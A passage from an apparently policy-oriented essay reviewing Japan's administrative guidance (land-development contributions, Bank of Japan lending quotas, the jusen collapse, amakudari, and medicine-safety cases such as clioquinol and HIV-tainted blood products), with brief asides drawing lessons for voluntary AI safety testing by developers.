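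New housing was filling the schools of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, so from the 1970s the city asked developers to win their neighbours' approval and to contribute land or money for public facilities. It refused water and sewer connections to those that did not comply. Kiharu Yamada, who owned a construction company, told the mayor that the guidance was neither a statute nor a regulation, largely ignored it, and won an injunction against the city in 1975. In 1978 prosecutors charged the mayor over the refusal to supply water, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. A year later, in a suit that Yamada brought as a taxpayer, the court made the mayor repay the city the cost of the criminal defence.

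The Supreme Court ruled on the contributions in a separate case on 18 February 1993. It accepted that Musashino's guidance had a good purpose and broad support among its citizens, but held that "administrative guidance may properly seek only contributions that are voluntary". It found that the city was forcing developers to contribute by withholding water from anyone who would not pay. After the ruling, developers could sue to get their money back.

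National ministries faced a similar limit. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, MITI did use its trade powers to enforce an unrelated policy a few years after the Sumitomo dispute, and the Tokyo District Court ruled this illegal.

The rulings protect a company less when the agency has discretion. Musashino had no right to refuse a water connection, so Yamada's case was simple once it reached court. Upham points out that a ministry that may lawfully choose between applicants can present retaliation as an ordinary choice. A developer that lost a government contract after refusing a safety test would have the same trouble proving why it lost. Pressure through a third party is even harder to challenge. If Sato had sued the Ministry of Finance, the ministry could have replied that it had only advised the banks and that Jonan had been free to lend.

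Outsiders had almost no access to the courts. In 1981, 117 shopkeepers in Iwate, in northern Japan, challenged MITI's recommendation on a new shopping centre. They alleged that the head of the local chamber of commerce, whose son was president of the company building the centre, had packed the review board with supporters of the plan, and that MITI's representative had attended none of the board's meetings. Upham thinks the allegations were largely accurate. The courts did not rule on them, because they held that the shopkeepers had no legal interest of their own in the matter. The appeal court added that a recommendation changes nobody's rights, so nobody can challenge it. Although a company could go to court over guidance that was too harsh, its competitors and customers could not challenge guidance that was too soft. Members of the public who suspected a government of accepting token safety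 tests would not have been able to sue either.

The Supreme Court relaxed the rule about recommendations on 15 July 2005. The governor of Toyama Prefecture had recommended that an applicant give up a planned hospital because the area already had enough beds. The applicant refused and received its permit, with a warning that the new hospital could not join the public health insurance system, on which almost every patient in Japan relies. The court held that the applicant could challenge the recommendation directly, although the law treated it as guidance, because refusing it was fairly certain to exclude the hospital from the insurance system and so, in practice, prevent it from opening. On this reasoning, the more reliably an agency punishes refusal, the more its request resembles an order. However, the case concerned the recipient of a recommendation, not outsiders like the Iwate shopkeepers.

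### The rules since 1993

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 turned much of the earlier case law into duties for officials. Parliament passed additions to the Act in 2014 that took effect in April 2015.

| Article | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Officials must stay within their agency's duties, rely on voluntary cooperation and not treat anyone worse for refusing | The company has to show that its refusal was the reason for the bad treatment |
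| 33 | If an applicant has made clear that it will not comply, officials may not obstruct its application by continuing to press | It covers only requests to withdraw or change an application |
| 34 | Officials may not compel obedience by parading permit powers that they cannot use or do not intend to use | It does not stop them from mentioning powers that they do intend to use |
| 35 | Officials must state the purpose and content of the request and who is responsible for it, and put this in writing if the company asks. Since 2015, an official who mentions a permit power must also cite its legal basis | Officials may decline to write it down if this would cause special administrative difficulty |
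| 36 | An agency that makes the same request of many companies must, as a rule, publish its common content | The same exception for special difficulty applies |
| 36-2 (added in 2014) | A company that officials have told to correct a violation may ask them to stop if the request does not meet the conditions in the statute | It covers only guidance that a statute provides for, and not cases where the company has already had a chance to explain itself |
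| 36-3 (added in 2014) | Anyone may ask an agency to act against a violation, by order or by guidance that a statute provides for | The agency investigates and decides for itself whether to act |

Article 37 addresses the tactic MITI had used on the retail chains. A notification that is complete in form now takes effect when it reaches the right office, whether or not the official wants to accept it. The Act does not cover guidance by local governments, the kind disputed in the Shinagawa and Musashino cases, but all 47 prefectures passed their own procedural ordinances between 1994 and 1996.

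For a company that wants to refuse, the right to a written statement is probably the most useful of these rules, because it provides evidence of what an official said in person. The right to ask that guidance stop would normally not cover a request for a voluntary safety test, since the agency would not be accusing the developer of a violation.

### Whether practice changed

Some companies soon used the Act. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, set up a hotline for complaints about officials, and Amakusa Gas, a distributor on the southern island of Kyushu, used it to resist MITI's attempts to make it come to terms with potential competitors before it expanded. Jonan Credit Bank, which had dropped Lions Oil on the government's advice ten years earlier, now offered savings accounts with a lottery attached and refused to clear them with the Ministry of Finance first. The ministry and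 the banks' trade association criticised it, but Jonan persevered and several other banks copied the idea. But the Keidanren official who ran the hotline complained that too many companies still hesitated to confront the bureaucracy.

MITI's reforms of the retail law in the early 1990s allowed many more stores to open, but officials made decisions in much the same way as before. The chair of one regional council that advised on new stores admitted that the council had never used the commercial data and usually just followed the local merchants' opinion. An official at one large retailer said that payments to local merchants continued at half their earlier level.

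In *System Change?* (2002), Ginsburg argued that the Act had brought no fundamental change because ministries, big business and the ruling party formed a closed network that resisted outside interference and limited the law's real effect. Upham was more hopeful in the mid-1990s and expected modest procedural rules to help future opponents. Both wrote before the hospital ruling and the 2014 amendments. The communications ministry's requests to LY in 2024 were at least written and public, unlike MITI's dealings with Sato. But the companies most afraid of an agency are also the least likely to ask it for a written statement, so requests that stay oral are hard to count.

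### Compliance and refusal without a dispute

Yamada won nearly everything a litigant could win, but most developers had followed guidance like Musashino's for a decade or more. Academic observers told Upham in interviews that most still did after the Supreme Court ruled, although the campaign had affected how much the towns could demand. The judgments alone are therefore a poor guide to whether developers followed such guidance. Developers may have paid because it was cheaper than suing, or because it got them better treatment than the law required.

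Firms could also refuse quietly, without going to the press or to court. In the 1950s the law barred companies from spinning cotton on spindles not registered with the government, and MITI allocated foreign currency for raw cotton according to the number of registered spindles. But MITI never properly enforced the ban, and hundreds of tiny firms bought raw cotton on a resale market and spun it on unregistered spindles. By 1961 they made nearly 15% of the industry's output.

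The disputes that reached the newspapers or the courts are therefore a poor sample. They involved stubborn people such as Sato and Yamada, or companies strong enough to risk a fight, and they arose where an agency had pushed unusually hard. They are good evidence of which threats an agency could carry out and which ones judges would stop, but not of how often ordinary companies did what officials asked, or whether they would have done the same without being asked. In the 1980s, for example, the large store chains were making money, so nobody defied MITI, and it issued no orders to large stores that decade.

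## Statistical studies of guidance to Japanese banks

Banks left better records of their response to guidance than property developers or retail chains, where nobody counted how many quietly did what officials asked. For about thirty years the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, told the large commercial banks every quarter how much they should lend. Trade magazines and newspapers printed the figures, so economists can compare the requests with what the banks lent. The main comparison is *Window Guidance by the Bank of Japan* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 1999), which the two economists followed up in *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005* (2007).

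### How the quotas worked

Under window guidance, the central bank held regular meetings at which it gave each guided bank a quota for loan growth, though no law required the bank to comply. It set the quota relative to the bank's loan growth in the same quarter of the previous year. If a bank had added 100 billion yen to its loans one spring, guidance of minus 20% meant that it should add only 80 billion the next spring.

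The central bank used lending quotas because it could not easily discourage borrowing by making loans more expensive. The finance ministry controlled almost all interest rates. Until about 1970, banks supplied more than 90% of the money that industry and commerce used to expand, so controlling bank loans came close to controlling investment.

Rhodes and Yoshino give two reasons why banks followed the guidance. First, the central bank lent to commercial banks at a lower rate than they paid to borrow from each other, so every bank wanted more of this cheap credit than it could get, and the central bank decided who got it. Second, a bank needed the finance ministry's approval to open a branch. Branches and cheap credit made a bank bigger, and a bigger bank received a bigger quota. According to *From Window Guidance to Interbank Rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018), a bank that ignored its quota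 could expect a smaller one later and worse terms from the central bank.

Rivalry also undermined guidance less among Japanese banks than it would among AI developers. The large banks all had lending quotas, so a bank that limited its lending was not the only one doing so.

### Whether the banks complied

Rhodes and Yoshino compared the lending quotas of the city banks, the dozen or so largest commercial banks, with their actual lending. They found high compliance in the first two decades after 1961 and signs of weakening in the final years. The follow-up reports that from 1964, when the data begin, to 1970, city bank lending stayed within 1% of the target in every quarter except the last of 1964.

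How strict that is depends on whether the 1% is a share of total loans or of the permitted increase. Suppose a bank has 1,000 billion yen of loans outstanding and may add 40 billion. If it adds 50 billion, it exceeds its allowance by a quarter, but its total is still within 1% of the target. Angrick and Yoshino's charts largely remove this doubt for later years. They collected the quotas for 1973 to 1991 by hand and compared them with the growth in loans, and for the city banks the two lines nearly overlap.

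It is less clear that the quotas always constrained the banks much. Angrick and Yoshino report that when monetary policy was loose, the central bank invited the banks to submit their own lending plans and basically approved them. A bank that met its quota in such a quarter had only done what it planned. Compliance is more informative in the quarters when the central bank was trying to slow lending, and several economists have argued that guidance worked better at those times. The banks probably wanted to lend more than they were allowed to then, since each could profit by borrowing cheaply from the central bank and lending the money on.

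Differences between banks suggest that the central bank's power to withhold loans helped secure compliance. The city banks were usually short of funds and depended on the central bank for loans. Smaller regional banks usually had more deposits than they could lend, so they needed the central bank less, and they strayed further from their quotas. But officials also cared less about the smaller banks, let them deviate further from their quotas, and for long periods gave some of them no quota at all.

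### Whether guidance controlled lending as a whole

Even if the city banks complied fully, total lending might not have changed, because companies they turned down might have borrowed the same amount from regional banks. Economists argued about this from the 1970s onwards. Rhodes and Yoshino tested the idea, which they called the displacement hypothesis, and rejected it, most firmly for the early years when the government regulated financial markets tightly.

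Angrick and Yoshino reached a similar result with a different method. They estimated how total commercial bank lending changed in the months after a change in the city banks' quotas, controlling for changes in interest rates and reserve requirements. Before September 1985, higher quotas led to clearly higher total lending. After that date, the effect was smaller, shorter and less certain. Until the mid-1980s, large companies could hardly issue bonds at home or abroad, so those that a city bank turned away had few other sources of funds.

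Both results may partly reflect demand for loans. If the central bank raised quotas because it expected demand to rise, lending would have risen anyway, and statistics of this kind can only partly separate the effect of the quotas from that of demand. Angrick and Yoshino also counted only lending by commercial banks, and by the late 1980s a good deal of money reached borrowers through other kinds of lender.

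The quotas also did little to make the loans safe. Banks usually took land as security, so a fall in land prices would leave them exposed. Rhodes and Yoshino found that the central bank tended to raise the quotas when land prices were rising, both before 1970 and in the two decades after. In Japan's six largest cities, land prices rose by an average of 20.5% a year between 1985 and 1990. For much of that time, the city banks kept fairly close to targets that allowed the boom to continue.

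### How the leverage wore out

From the 1970s, Japan gradually deregulated its financial markets. Large companies began to raise money by selling bonds and shares, and banks looked for new borrowers to replace them. The finance ministry relaxed its limits on branches and cash machines, so it had less to offer banks that cooperated. Banks still judged their branch managers by how fast loans grew, so the temptation to exceed a quota was no weaker than before.

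A review by Bank of Japan economists, *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment* (Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues, 2010), adds that the central bank's low official interest rate weakened guidance further in the late 1980s. The central bank was using quotas to ask for restraint while making credit cheap. It gave up window guidance in 1991.

Compliance weakened at about the time the authorities lost their leverage, as one would expect if banks had complied because of that leverage. The timing does not prove this, because competition, interest rates and the banks' customers all changed in the same years. The other obvious explanation for the early compliance is a Japanese habit of deferring to officials, but that alone does not account for why compliance weakened just as branches and cheap credit became easier to get.

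### The lenders that guidance did not reach

Banks, insurers and securities firms had founded seven housing-loan companies (*jusen*) in the early 1970s to lend to home buyers. The *jusen* took no deposits, so the finance ministry's authority over banks did not cover them. An advisory panel reported in 1973 that there was little need to regulate them for the time being. The ministry could "investigate" them, a power its officials considered weaker than the power to "inspect", but it apparently did not do so until 1991.

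Milhaupt and West (2004), in *The “Jusen Problem”*, describe how the founders used this freedom. Nearly 90% of the *jusen*'s directors came from the founding institutions. A bank that did not want a risky or disreputable borrower on its own books could introduce the borrower to its *jusen*, often for a large fee. At some *jusen*, more than half the loans came from such introductions. Bankers widely understood that the founders also used the *jusen* to avoid limits on their own lending and to get rid of bad loans.

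Meanwhile, the banks had moved into ordinary home loans, the business they had set up the *jusen* to handle. In 1980 the *jusen* lent 317 billion yen to individuals and 15 billion to companies. In 1990 they lent 265 billion to individuals and 973 billion to companies, many of them property developers and speculators.

In March 1990 the finance ministry tried to stop the speculation by issuing guidance to the banks. A circular asked each bank to let its property lending grow no faster than its total lending, and to report its loans to property companies, builders and lenders such as the *jusen*. A companion circular asked the farm cooperatives, which ran a large banking network, to limit their property lending too, but did not ask them to report their loans to the *jusen*. Neither circular restricted what the *jusen* lent to developers.

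The cooperatives had a lot of money to invest because farmers near the cities had been selling land at boom prices and depositing the proceeds, and few farmers wanted loans. A cooperative could lend any amount to a *jusen*, which could lend it all to a developer. In 1990 the cooperatives' loans to the *jusen* rose from 2.9 to 4.9 trillion yen.

Milhaupt and West attribute this jump directly to the circular, but the cooperatives were already increasing their lending to the *jusen*. Their loans stood at 5.6 trillion yen in 1992, after growing almost sixfold in seven years, which implies about 1 trillion in 1985. The loans had therefore roughly tripled before the circular was issued. The circular probably accelerated this growth by closing the direct route from banks to developers and leaving the indirect one open.

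The circular's failure was one of coverage, and perfect obedience by every bank would not have cured it.

### What the clean-up cost

Land prices soon fell, and the ministry finally sent investigators to the *jusen* in 1991. They found that borrowers had stopped paying on 4.6 trillion yen of loans, 38% of the total. The ministry responded with more guidance, supervising five-year rescue plans that relied on lower interest rates and cost cuts. When those failed, it turned down Sanwa Bank's proposal to fully restructure the *jusen* that Sanwa had founded, and arranged ten-year plans instead. The founders gave up all interest on their loans, other banks cut their rate to 2.5%, and the cooperatives cut theirs to 4.5%.

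In February 1993, the head of the finance ministry's banking bureau promised the agriculture ministry in a memorandum that the finance ministry would "take responsibility for guiding" the parties so that the cooperatives bore no further burden. The aim was to keep the cooperatives from withdrawing their money. The finance ministry had no legal power to guarantee loans. When the memorandum became public two years later, officials of the two ministries disagreed about what it meant.

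During the delay, bad loans at the *jusen* grew by 75% between the first investigation and a second one in August 1995. By then 6.27 trillion yen, nearly 60% of their total lending, was unrecoverable, and by September all seven companies were insolvent. The lenders had to divide an immediate loss of about 7.5 trillion yen, or 75 billion dollars at the rate Milhaupt and West use.

The lenders could not agree how to divide the losses. In an ordinary bankruptcy, each would have lost in proportion to its loans, which meant 3.2 trillion yen for the cooperatives and 2.1 trillion for the founders. The cooperatives cited the memorandum to argue that the founders should bear the entire 7.5 trillion. The ministry had informally guided the *jusen*'s owners and lenders for years, but no rule determined who would pay if the guidance failed, so nobody was sure who was responsible.

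### Retired officials on the payroll

The finance ministry also had personal ties to the *jusen*. By 1995, ten of the 26 men who had served as presidents of these companies were former ministry officials, as were seven of the 11 chairmen. Milhaupt and West argue that serving officials did not like to criticise men who had once been their superiors.

Under the practice of *amakudari*, literally "descent from heaven", ministries found posts in the industries they oversaw for officials who retired in middle age. Health officials, for example, went to drug companies. Large banks already had staff in daily contact with the ministry that oversaw them, so smaller banks had more reason to hire a former official.

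The suspicion is that banks gave retired officials posts in return for gentler inspections. A strict inspection can cost a bank money by forcing it to write off loans or raise capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses. The ministry also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the bank to hire the next official who retires, and the inspectors know that they will need posts themselves one day. The bank could then take more risk than its competitors without getting into trouble, even if nobody offered or accepted a bribe.

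Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu tested this argument in *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001). They compared regional banks that had taken on retired officials with those that had not, using data on more than 120 banks and about 200 officials between 1977 and 1992. They concluded that the relationship, which they called implicit collusion, had enabled banks to take more risk.

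This kind of comparison does not show whether the banks were already weak when the retired officials arrived. If the ministry sent officials to rescue weak banks, the banks with officials would look worse than the others even if the officials helped them. Van Rixtel and Hassink examined that possibility in *Monitoring the Monitors* by asking whether the authorities used retirement posts as a tool of supervision. They found that retired officials of the ministry and the central bank did move into banks with poor profits, but also that these appointments led to more lending to risky industries, which one would not expect of a rescue.

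### Three cautious banks and two failures

In *The role of financial elites in banking supervision in Japan*, Hotori (2016) defends at least some of the retired officials. Hotori traced the careers of 49 heads of the finance ministry's inspection department and 26 of their counterparts at the central bank. Nearly half in each group later became presidents or executives of banks. Hotori then took three regional banks that former chief inspectors ran during the boom and compared their average results for 1985 to 1999 with those of other banks.

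| Bank or group | Loans as a share of deposits | Capital as a share of assets | Yearly growth of loans | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jouyo Bank | 74.9% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 0.13% |
| Oita Bank | 72.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 0.18% |
| Nishi-Nippon Bank | 84.5% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 0.15% |
| All regional banks | 77.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 0.16% |
| All second-tier regional banks | 83.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% | −0.02% |

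Hotori reads these figures as a sign of caution, since loans at all three banks grew more slowly than at the average regional bank. Some individual lending decisions fit this reading. Jouyo's managers told their branches early in 1990 to stop increasing loans. Oita refused to finance the holiday resorts that local governments were promoting, except for a Hello Kitty theme park that turned out to be profitable.

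The numbers are weaker evidence than the stories. The differences are small, and Oita held less capital than the average regional bank. Slow growth over these fifteen years also does not show caution. The second-tier banks had the slowest average growth and the worst results. Their loans grew by about 8% a year during the boom, but the average also includes the slump that followed. The stories come partly from interviews with the banks' own former presidents.

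Hotori also left second-tier banks out of the comparison, although more of the ministry's former chief inspectors went to those banks than to ordinary regional ones. At least one of these inspectors, Kunio Otani, arrived too late to do much harm. The ministry unofficially asked him to join Tokuyo City Bank in 1990, when it was already in serious difficulty, and the bank failed in 1997.

Hyogo Bank is harder to explain in this way. Toyoteru Ito, a former chief examiner of the central bank, joined it in 1977 and became president in 1981, well before the boom. From 1985 to 1990 its loans grew by 16% a year, twice the rate of similar banks, and it failed in 1995. Hotori blames Ito's predecessor, who stayed on as chairman and kept control. That may be right, but it would mean that Ito lacked either the power or the will to restrain the bank.

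Hotori found that only two former heads of the inspection department had joined the housing-loan companies known as *jusen*. Milhaupt and West found many more, but they counted former officials from the whole ministry.

Most likely, the ministry sent many retired officials to banks that were already weak, and their presence did not make those banks safer and sometimes let them take more risk. Van Rixtel and Hassink's results support both claims, but some doubt remains about the officials' effect, because a failing bank may gamble on risky loans whoever sits on its board. Hotori attributes most of the bad loans to presidents who had risen within their own banks and to a government that encouraged the boom. The evidence doesn't support the popular view that retired officials were the main cause of the banking crisis.

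Inspection could also fail when no favours were involved. Hotori cites a 1996 study by Hisahiko Saito, which found several cases where examiners had precise information about a bank's condition but their superiors, who shared the government's optimism about the economy, did not act on it. The ministry also did not treat inspection as specialist work. From 1965 to 1998, almost all the heads of its inspection department were lawyers by training, and they stayed for little more than a year on average. Officials who expect AI to turn out well could similarly fail to act when testers working under them find a dangerous ability.

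### Rules, inspectors and penalties after 1998

In January 1998 two of the finance ministry's bank examiners were arrested for bribery. Later that year the government moved inspection from the ministry to a new Financial Supervisory Agency and put a senior prosecutor in charge. In April 1999 the agency published a manual for its inspectors, who would check whether a bank had a system for obeying the rules, whether it had written standards, whether anyone made sure the system worked, and whether staff who broke the rules faced penalties. The agency also largely stopped giving firms private advice on what they might do.

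Its first famous case was against a foreign group, Credit Suisse, whose derivatives company in Tokyo had been selling "window-dressing" products, complicated transactions that let clients keep losses out of their published accounts. Forty inspectors arrived without warning in January 1999. Managers and staff, including the company's own compliance officer, hid and shredded documents. Karaki reports in *Regulation and Compliance in Japanese Financial Institutions* that the agency revoked the company's banking licence that July. A court later fined the company 40 million yen and convicted the former head of its Tokyo office.

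The finance ministry had treated similar conduct very differently. Yamaichi, Japan's fourth-largest securities firm, collapsed in 1997 after hiding losses of 291.4 billion yen. According to the firm's internal report, ministry officials had told its executives to move the losses abroad and then "sort it out somehow as quickly as possible". When Dai-Ichi Kangyo, a large bank, obstructed an inspection, the ministry filed a criminal complaint, but its only administrative penalty was an order to improve the bank's compliance system.

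Karaki thinks the agency punished Credit Suisse mainly for the obstruction and less for the products. Deutsche Securities had also sold window-dressing products, but it cooperated with the inspectors. The agency suspended parts of its business for between two days and two weeks and barred it from seeking approval for some new derivatives business for six months. If Karaki is right, the agency punished hiding evidence much more heavily than the original offence. In the cost model of voluntary testing, this makes it riskier to pretend to comply. Credit Suisse's penalty was still lighter than it looked, because the group kept its other Japanese companies and could move staff into them.

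Karaki, who worked in the compliance department of J.P. Morgan Chase, sees real improvement in the agency's inspections. The agency hired temporary inspectors who understood the products. They examined the Credit Suisse group as a whole, whereas the ministry had looked at one company at a time. British regulators helped them investigate the head office in London.

These cases show that the new agency could find concealed transactions and was willing to punish a large firm. Judging whether Japanese banks as a whole became safer or hid fewer losses would require figures from before and after 1998. The firms in these cases were all foreign and had never had the close relations with the ministry that Japanese banks had, so punishing them was a weaker test of the agency's independence. The agency's deputy head did, however, promise to treat foreign and Japanese firms exactly the same.

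The change also had drawbacks. Under the old system, Japanese firms brought new products to the ministry before selling them, so officials learned about the market without having to search. The new agency told firms to follow the written law, which was vague about window-dressing. Several foreign firms complained that it had punished them under a rule it had never announced. Karaki did not want the old private understandings back, but thought the agency and the firms still needed some way to talk before a product went on sale. One model was the American no-action letter, in which a regulator tells a firm in writing whether it would object to a particular plan.

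## Inquiries and trials over medicine safety in Japan

A central bank that asks banks to lend less can check the result in their accounts. Health officials depend largely on what a medicine's maker tells them about its safety, so it is harder to know whether the company has complied. The best evidence comes from trials and official inquiries, which can obtain company memos and the minutes of closed meetings, but these usually follow a disaster. If a company quietly withdraws a dangerous medicine because an official asked it to, no trial or inquiry follows. Inquiries can therefore show how guidance failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails. They also judge officials with the benefit of hindsight.

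### Reporting side effects by request

After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, the United States tightened its drug law. Japan's health ministry responded mainly with administrative guidance, according to its white paper *厚生白書（昭和54年版）* (1979).

From 1967, Japan's health ministry asked companies to report the side effects of each new drug for at least two years after approval. In 1971 it extended the request to older drugs, when doctors told the company about an unknown or serious reaction. These dates come from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's (2009) inquiry into hepatitis infections caused by blood products. A draft of the inquiry lists three weaknesses in the system. Only selected hospitals sent in reports, the requests had little legal force, and people did not think of a virus in a medicine as a side effect. A binding law would have fixed only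 the second. Companies that obeyed it fully could still have left infections out of their reports, because nobody had thought to ask about them.

### Clioquinol

In the mid-1950s, people in Japan began having stomach pain and diarrhoea followed by numbness in the legs, and some went blind. Doctors named the illness SMON, short for subacute myelo-optico-neuropathy. About 11,000 people developed it, according to Suzuka Hospital's *SMONの基礎知識*. The cause was clioquinol, a common stomach medicine.

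Kyoko Kawada (2019), an archivist at Hosei University, traces decades of warnings about clioquinol in *スモンの会全国連絡協議会・薬害スモン関係資料公開の意義と課題*. A 1935 report from Argentina suggested that the drug damaged the nerves. Japan classed it as a powerful drug the next year, but lifted the classification in 1939 and expanded production for the military. In 1960 American regulators told the manufacturer, Ciba, that only people with serious illnesses such as amoebic dysentery should take it. Japanese companies kept mass-producing it. Most researchers in Japan suspected that a virus was causing the nerve disease. In 1964 a cluster of cases appeared in Toda, near Tokyo, after local officials had given households clioquinol to prevent diarrhoea before the Olympic rowing.

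In August 1970 the neurologist Tadao Tsubaki told the ministry that SMON was linked to clioquinol. He presented the finding to other neurologists on 5 September, and the ministry halted sales three days later. The epidemic, which had peaked in 1969 when more than 800 people fell ill in a single quarter, ended after the halt.

The ministry apparently achieved this by request. Under the drug law of 1960, the minister could inspect factories, order tests, have defective medicines destroyed and revoke a company's licence. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's hepatitis inquiry, the emergency power to suspend sales did not exist until 1979.

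Guidance therefore probably worked in the case of clioquinol. The companies stopped selling the drug although they disputed the reason. Kawada found that in 1974 the three manufacturers that patients were suing still denied that it caused SMON. But refusing would have gained them little, because few doctors would have kept prescribing a drug that the newspapers linked to blindness. Compliance was also easy to check, since the drug was either on sale or not.

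The serious failure came earlier, when officials could have asked for limits on clioquinol but did not. Once they knew what to ask for, guidance took effect within days, but it had done little to help them find that out.

### What the law added in 1979

Patients won in all nine district courts that ruled on SMON in 1978 and 1979. In September 1979 the government and the companies accepted responsibility and settled. Parliament had amended the drug law a week earlier, and the amendments took effect in 1980, according to the ministry's *厚生白書（昭和56年版）* (1981). The amendments mostly gave legal force to measures the ministry had been carrying out through requests.

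| Measure | Before the amendment | Under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping sales in an emergency | Request to the company | The minister can order a temporary halt |
| Recall | Request to the company | The minister can order it in specified cases, for instance after cancelling a drug's approval |
| Follow-up of new drugs | Side-effect reports, by request since 1967 | The company must study the drug in use, and the minister re-examines it, normally after six years |
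| Review of older drugs | By request since 1971 | Compulsory for drugs the minister designates |
| Manufacturing standards | Ministry guidelines, in use since 1976 | Standards with a basis in law |

The requests had led to withdrawals by then. The white paper reports that products containing vinyl chloride came off the market in 1974, and products containing urethane in 1975. By 1979, the ministry had assessed 11,350 products in its review of older drugs. It judged 447 of them useless and told their makers to stop production and recall them. This record suggests that guidance can remove products from the market fairly routinely. But the ministry was describing its own work, and it counted the instructions it gave rather than the packets returned. A company also loses less by giving up one old product among many than by giving up its main source of income.

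Officials did not always use the powers they already had. In 1978 inspectors found violations at 17,073 premises that made or sold medicines and similar goods. Manufacturers received one suspension and eight orders to report, and sellers received 82 formal penalties. Many of the violations were probably minor. In a more serious case, according to the hepatitis inquiry, a blood product called fibrinogen infected patients. The minister used none of the powers from 1979 until June 1988, although a cluster of infections in Aomori, in northern Japan, had come to light in 1987.

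### What officials knew about tainted blood

People with haemophilia lack a protein that makes blood clot. From the 1970s they could inject it as a concentrate, which companies made by pooling plasma from hundreds or thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. *Blood Justice* (Feldman, 2000), which compares Japan, France and the United States, reports that more than 90% of Japan's supply came from the United States, where companies paid people for their plasma.

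American health officials reported the first three haemophiliacs with AIDS in July 1982. In March 1983, American regulators approved a concentrate heated to kill viruses.

The Tokyo District Court later described what Japanese officials knew that summer, in an opinion quoted in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's hepatitis inquiry. The ministry's AIDS study group was already assuming that a virus was the likely cause. In June and July, the official in charge of blood products learned that the manufacturer Baxter had voluntarily recalled concentrates made with plasma from donors suspected of having AIDS. On 18 July, this official appears to have suggested importing heated products at once, without Japanese clinical trials. In late August, an American government expert diagnosed AIDS in a patient at Teikyo University whose case the study group had left undecided. The inquiry concluded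 that the ministry could have recognised the danger by then.

The emergency import never happened. According to Feldman, the ministry was reluctant to rely on American safety data and wanted its own tests. It approved heated factor VIII, the concentrate for haemophilia A, in July 1985, 28 months after the United States did. In this case, asking for more tests prolonged the use of unheated concentrate, which was far more dangerous than the heated product being tested.

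HIV infected about 2,000 of Japan's 5,000 haemophiliacs. Close to half of American and French haemophiliacs were infected too, so Japan's reliance on guidance can't be the only explanation. The United States had approved heat-treated blood products much earlier than Japan, but Feldman found that they were not widely available in any of the three countries until mid-1985. Industry dominated the advisory committee that was America's closest equivalent to a central authority on blood.

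### The stock that nobody recalled

Feldman writes that blood concentrates were virtually free of HIV in all three countries by late 1985, but this was not true of factor IX concentrate in Japan. Factor IX was used to treat haemophilia B, and doctors also gave it to people with liver disease to stop bleeding during surgery.

In July 1985, the ministry told companies that it would approve heated factor IX quickly and accept much simpler trials. In December, it approved products from Green Cross and Cutter Japan. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2008) records that the two companies could then supply more heated factor IX than they had ever sold untreated. That same month, members of two advisory bodies said that the ministry should tell people to stop using untreated products, and officials recorded this in the minutes. The ministry then let the companies decide what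 to do with their untreated stock.

Companies had responded quickly when the ministry urged them to apply for approval of a new product they could sell. A recall would have cost them money, and the ministry did not ask for one. In December both companies were waiting for approvals, so the ministry had considerable leverage and could have asked them to withdraw the old product in return.

An appeal judgment published by the Courts of Japan describes internal documents that show how Green Cross used its discretion. The company began selling heated factor IX on 10 January 1986. The day before, it had ordered staff, in its president's name, to keep supplying the untreated product to loyal customers and to save the heated one for customers that a competitor might win over. Staff were also to say that the untreated product came from Japanese plasma and carried almost no risk of AIDS, although much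 of the plasma was American. The company had been making this claim since June 1985, and its president had declined to withdraw it because a retraction would damage the company's reputation.

Prosecutors later charged the company's president and vice-president, whose lawyers argued that the heated product had been in short supply, with only 3,326 bottles delivered by the end of January. The judges rejected this argument, finding that the company had never sold many more than 1,450 bottles of the untreated product in a month in late 1985 and could expect further deliveries of the heated product. By March it had too many heated bottles. The judges suspected that the real reason was the company's large stock of the untreated product, which also earned a higher margin.

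In April 1986, a hospital in Osaka gave a patient with liver disease three bottles of an untreated blood product. The patient contracted HIV and died in 1995. In 1988, after haemophiliacs began seeking compensation, a Green Cross executive had the production records altered to show only Japanese plasma.

The appeal court sentenced the president to 18 months in prison and the vice-president to 14 months, somewhat less than the trial court had. They had argued that the ministry never asked them to stop. The judges agreed that the ministry should have given at least some guidance, but held that a manufacturer has the first and final responsibility for its products.

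The president, Renzo Matsushita, was a former health ministry official who had joined the company through *amakudari*. The ministry may have been protecting him, but it also took no action over Cutter's old stock, and the Supreme Court's account of the ministry's inaction does not mention personal ties.

A request might not have been enough. Green Cross was willing to lie to hospitals and later to falsify its records, so it might have promised a recall and carried out only part of it. Officials would have had to count the bottles to be sure the recall was complete.

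By May 1996, 1,868 people in Japan had contracted HIV from untreated concentrates and 438 had died. The government and five manufacturers had settled with the first 118 plaintiffs that March for 45 million yen each. The state paid 40% of this and the companies 60%, according to an overview by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

### When an official has a duty to act

Prosecutors also charged Akihito Matsumura, who had run the ministry's biologics division since July 1984. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended one-year sentence over the Osaka patient's death. He was the first Japanese bureaucrat convicted for a decision made in office, according to *Ex-health official guilty in patient's AIDS death* (2001) in The Japan Times. The court acquitted him over the death of another patient, a haemophiliac who had received untreated factor VIII in May and June 1985, before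 the heat-treated version was on sale.

Matsumura appealed, and his lawyers argued that guidance only encourages voluntary action, so no official can have a duty to give it. They added that companies and doctors were mainly responsible for drug safety, and that other divisions held the powers to compel a company.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in March 2008. It accepted that "it is not a legal duty to give administrative guidance", and that an official who fails to act does not normally commit a crime. But it found this case different for three reasons. Officials could foresee that continued use would almost inevitably infect patients, most of whom would die. Doctors and patients could not tell which bottles were contaminated. The state had approved the products, so companies were likely to keep selling them unless the state announced a clear policy.

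The danger was therefore serious enough to justify compulsory powers, and Matsumura had to take adequate measures against it. He could encourage the companies to act voluntarily instead of using an order, if he could reasonably expect that to work. He also had to consult the divisions that held the powers he lacked.

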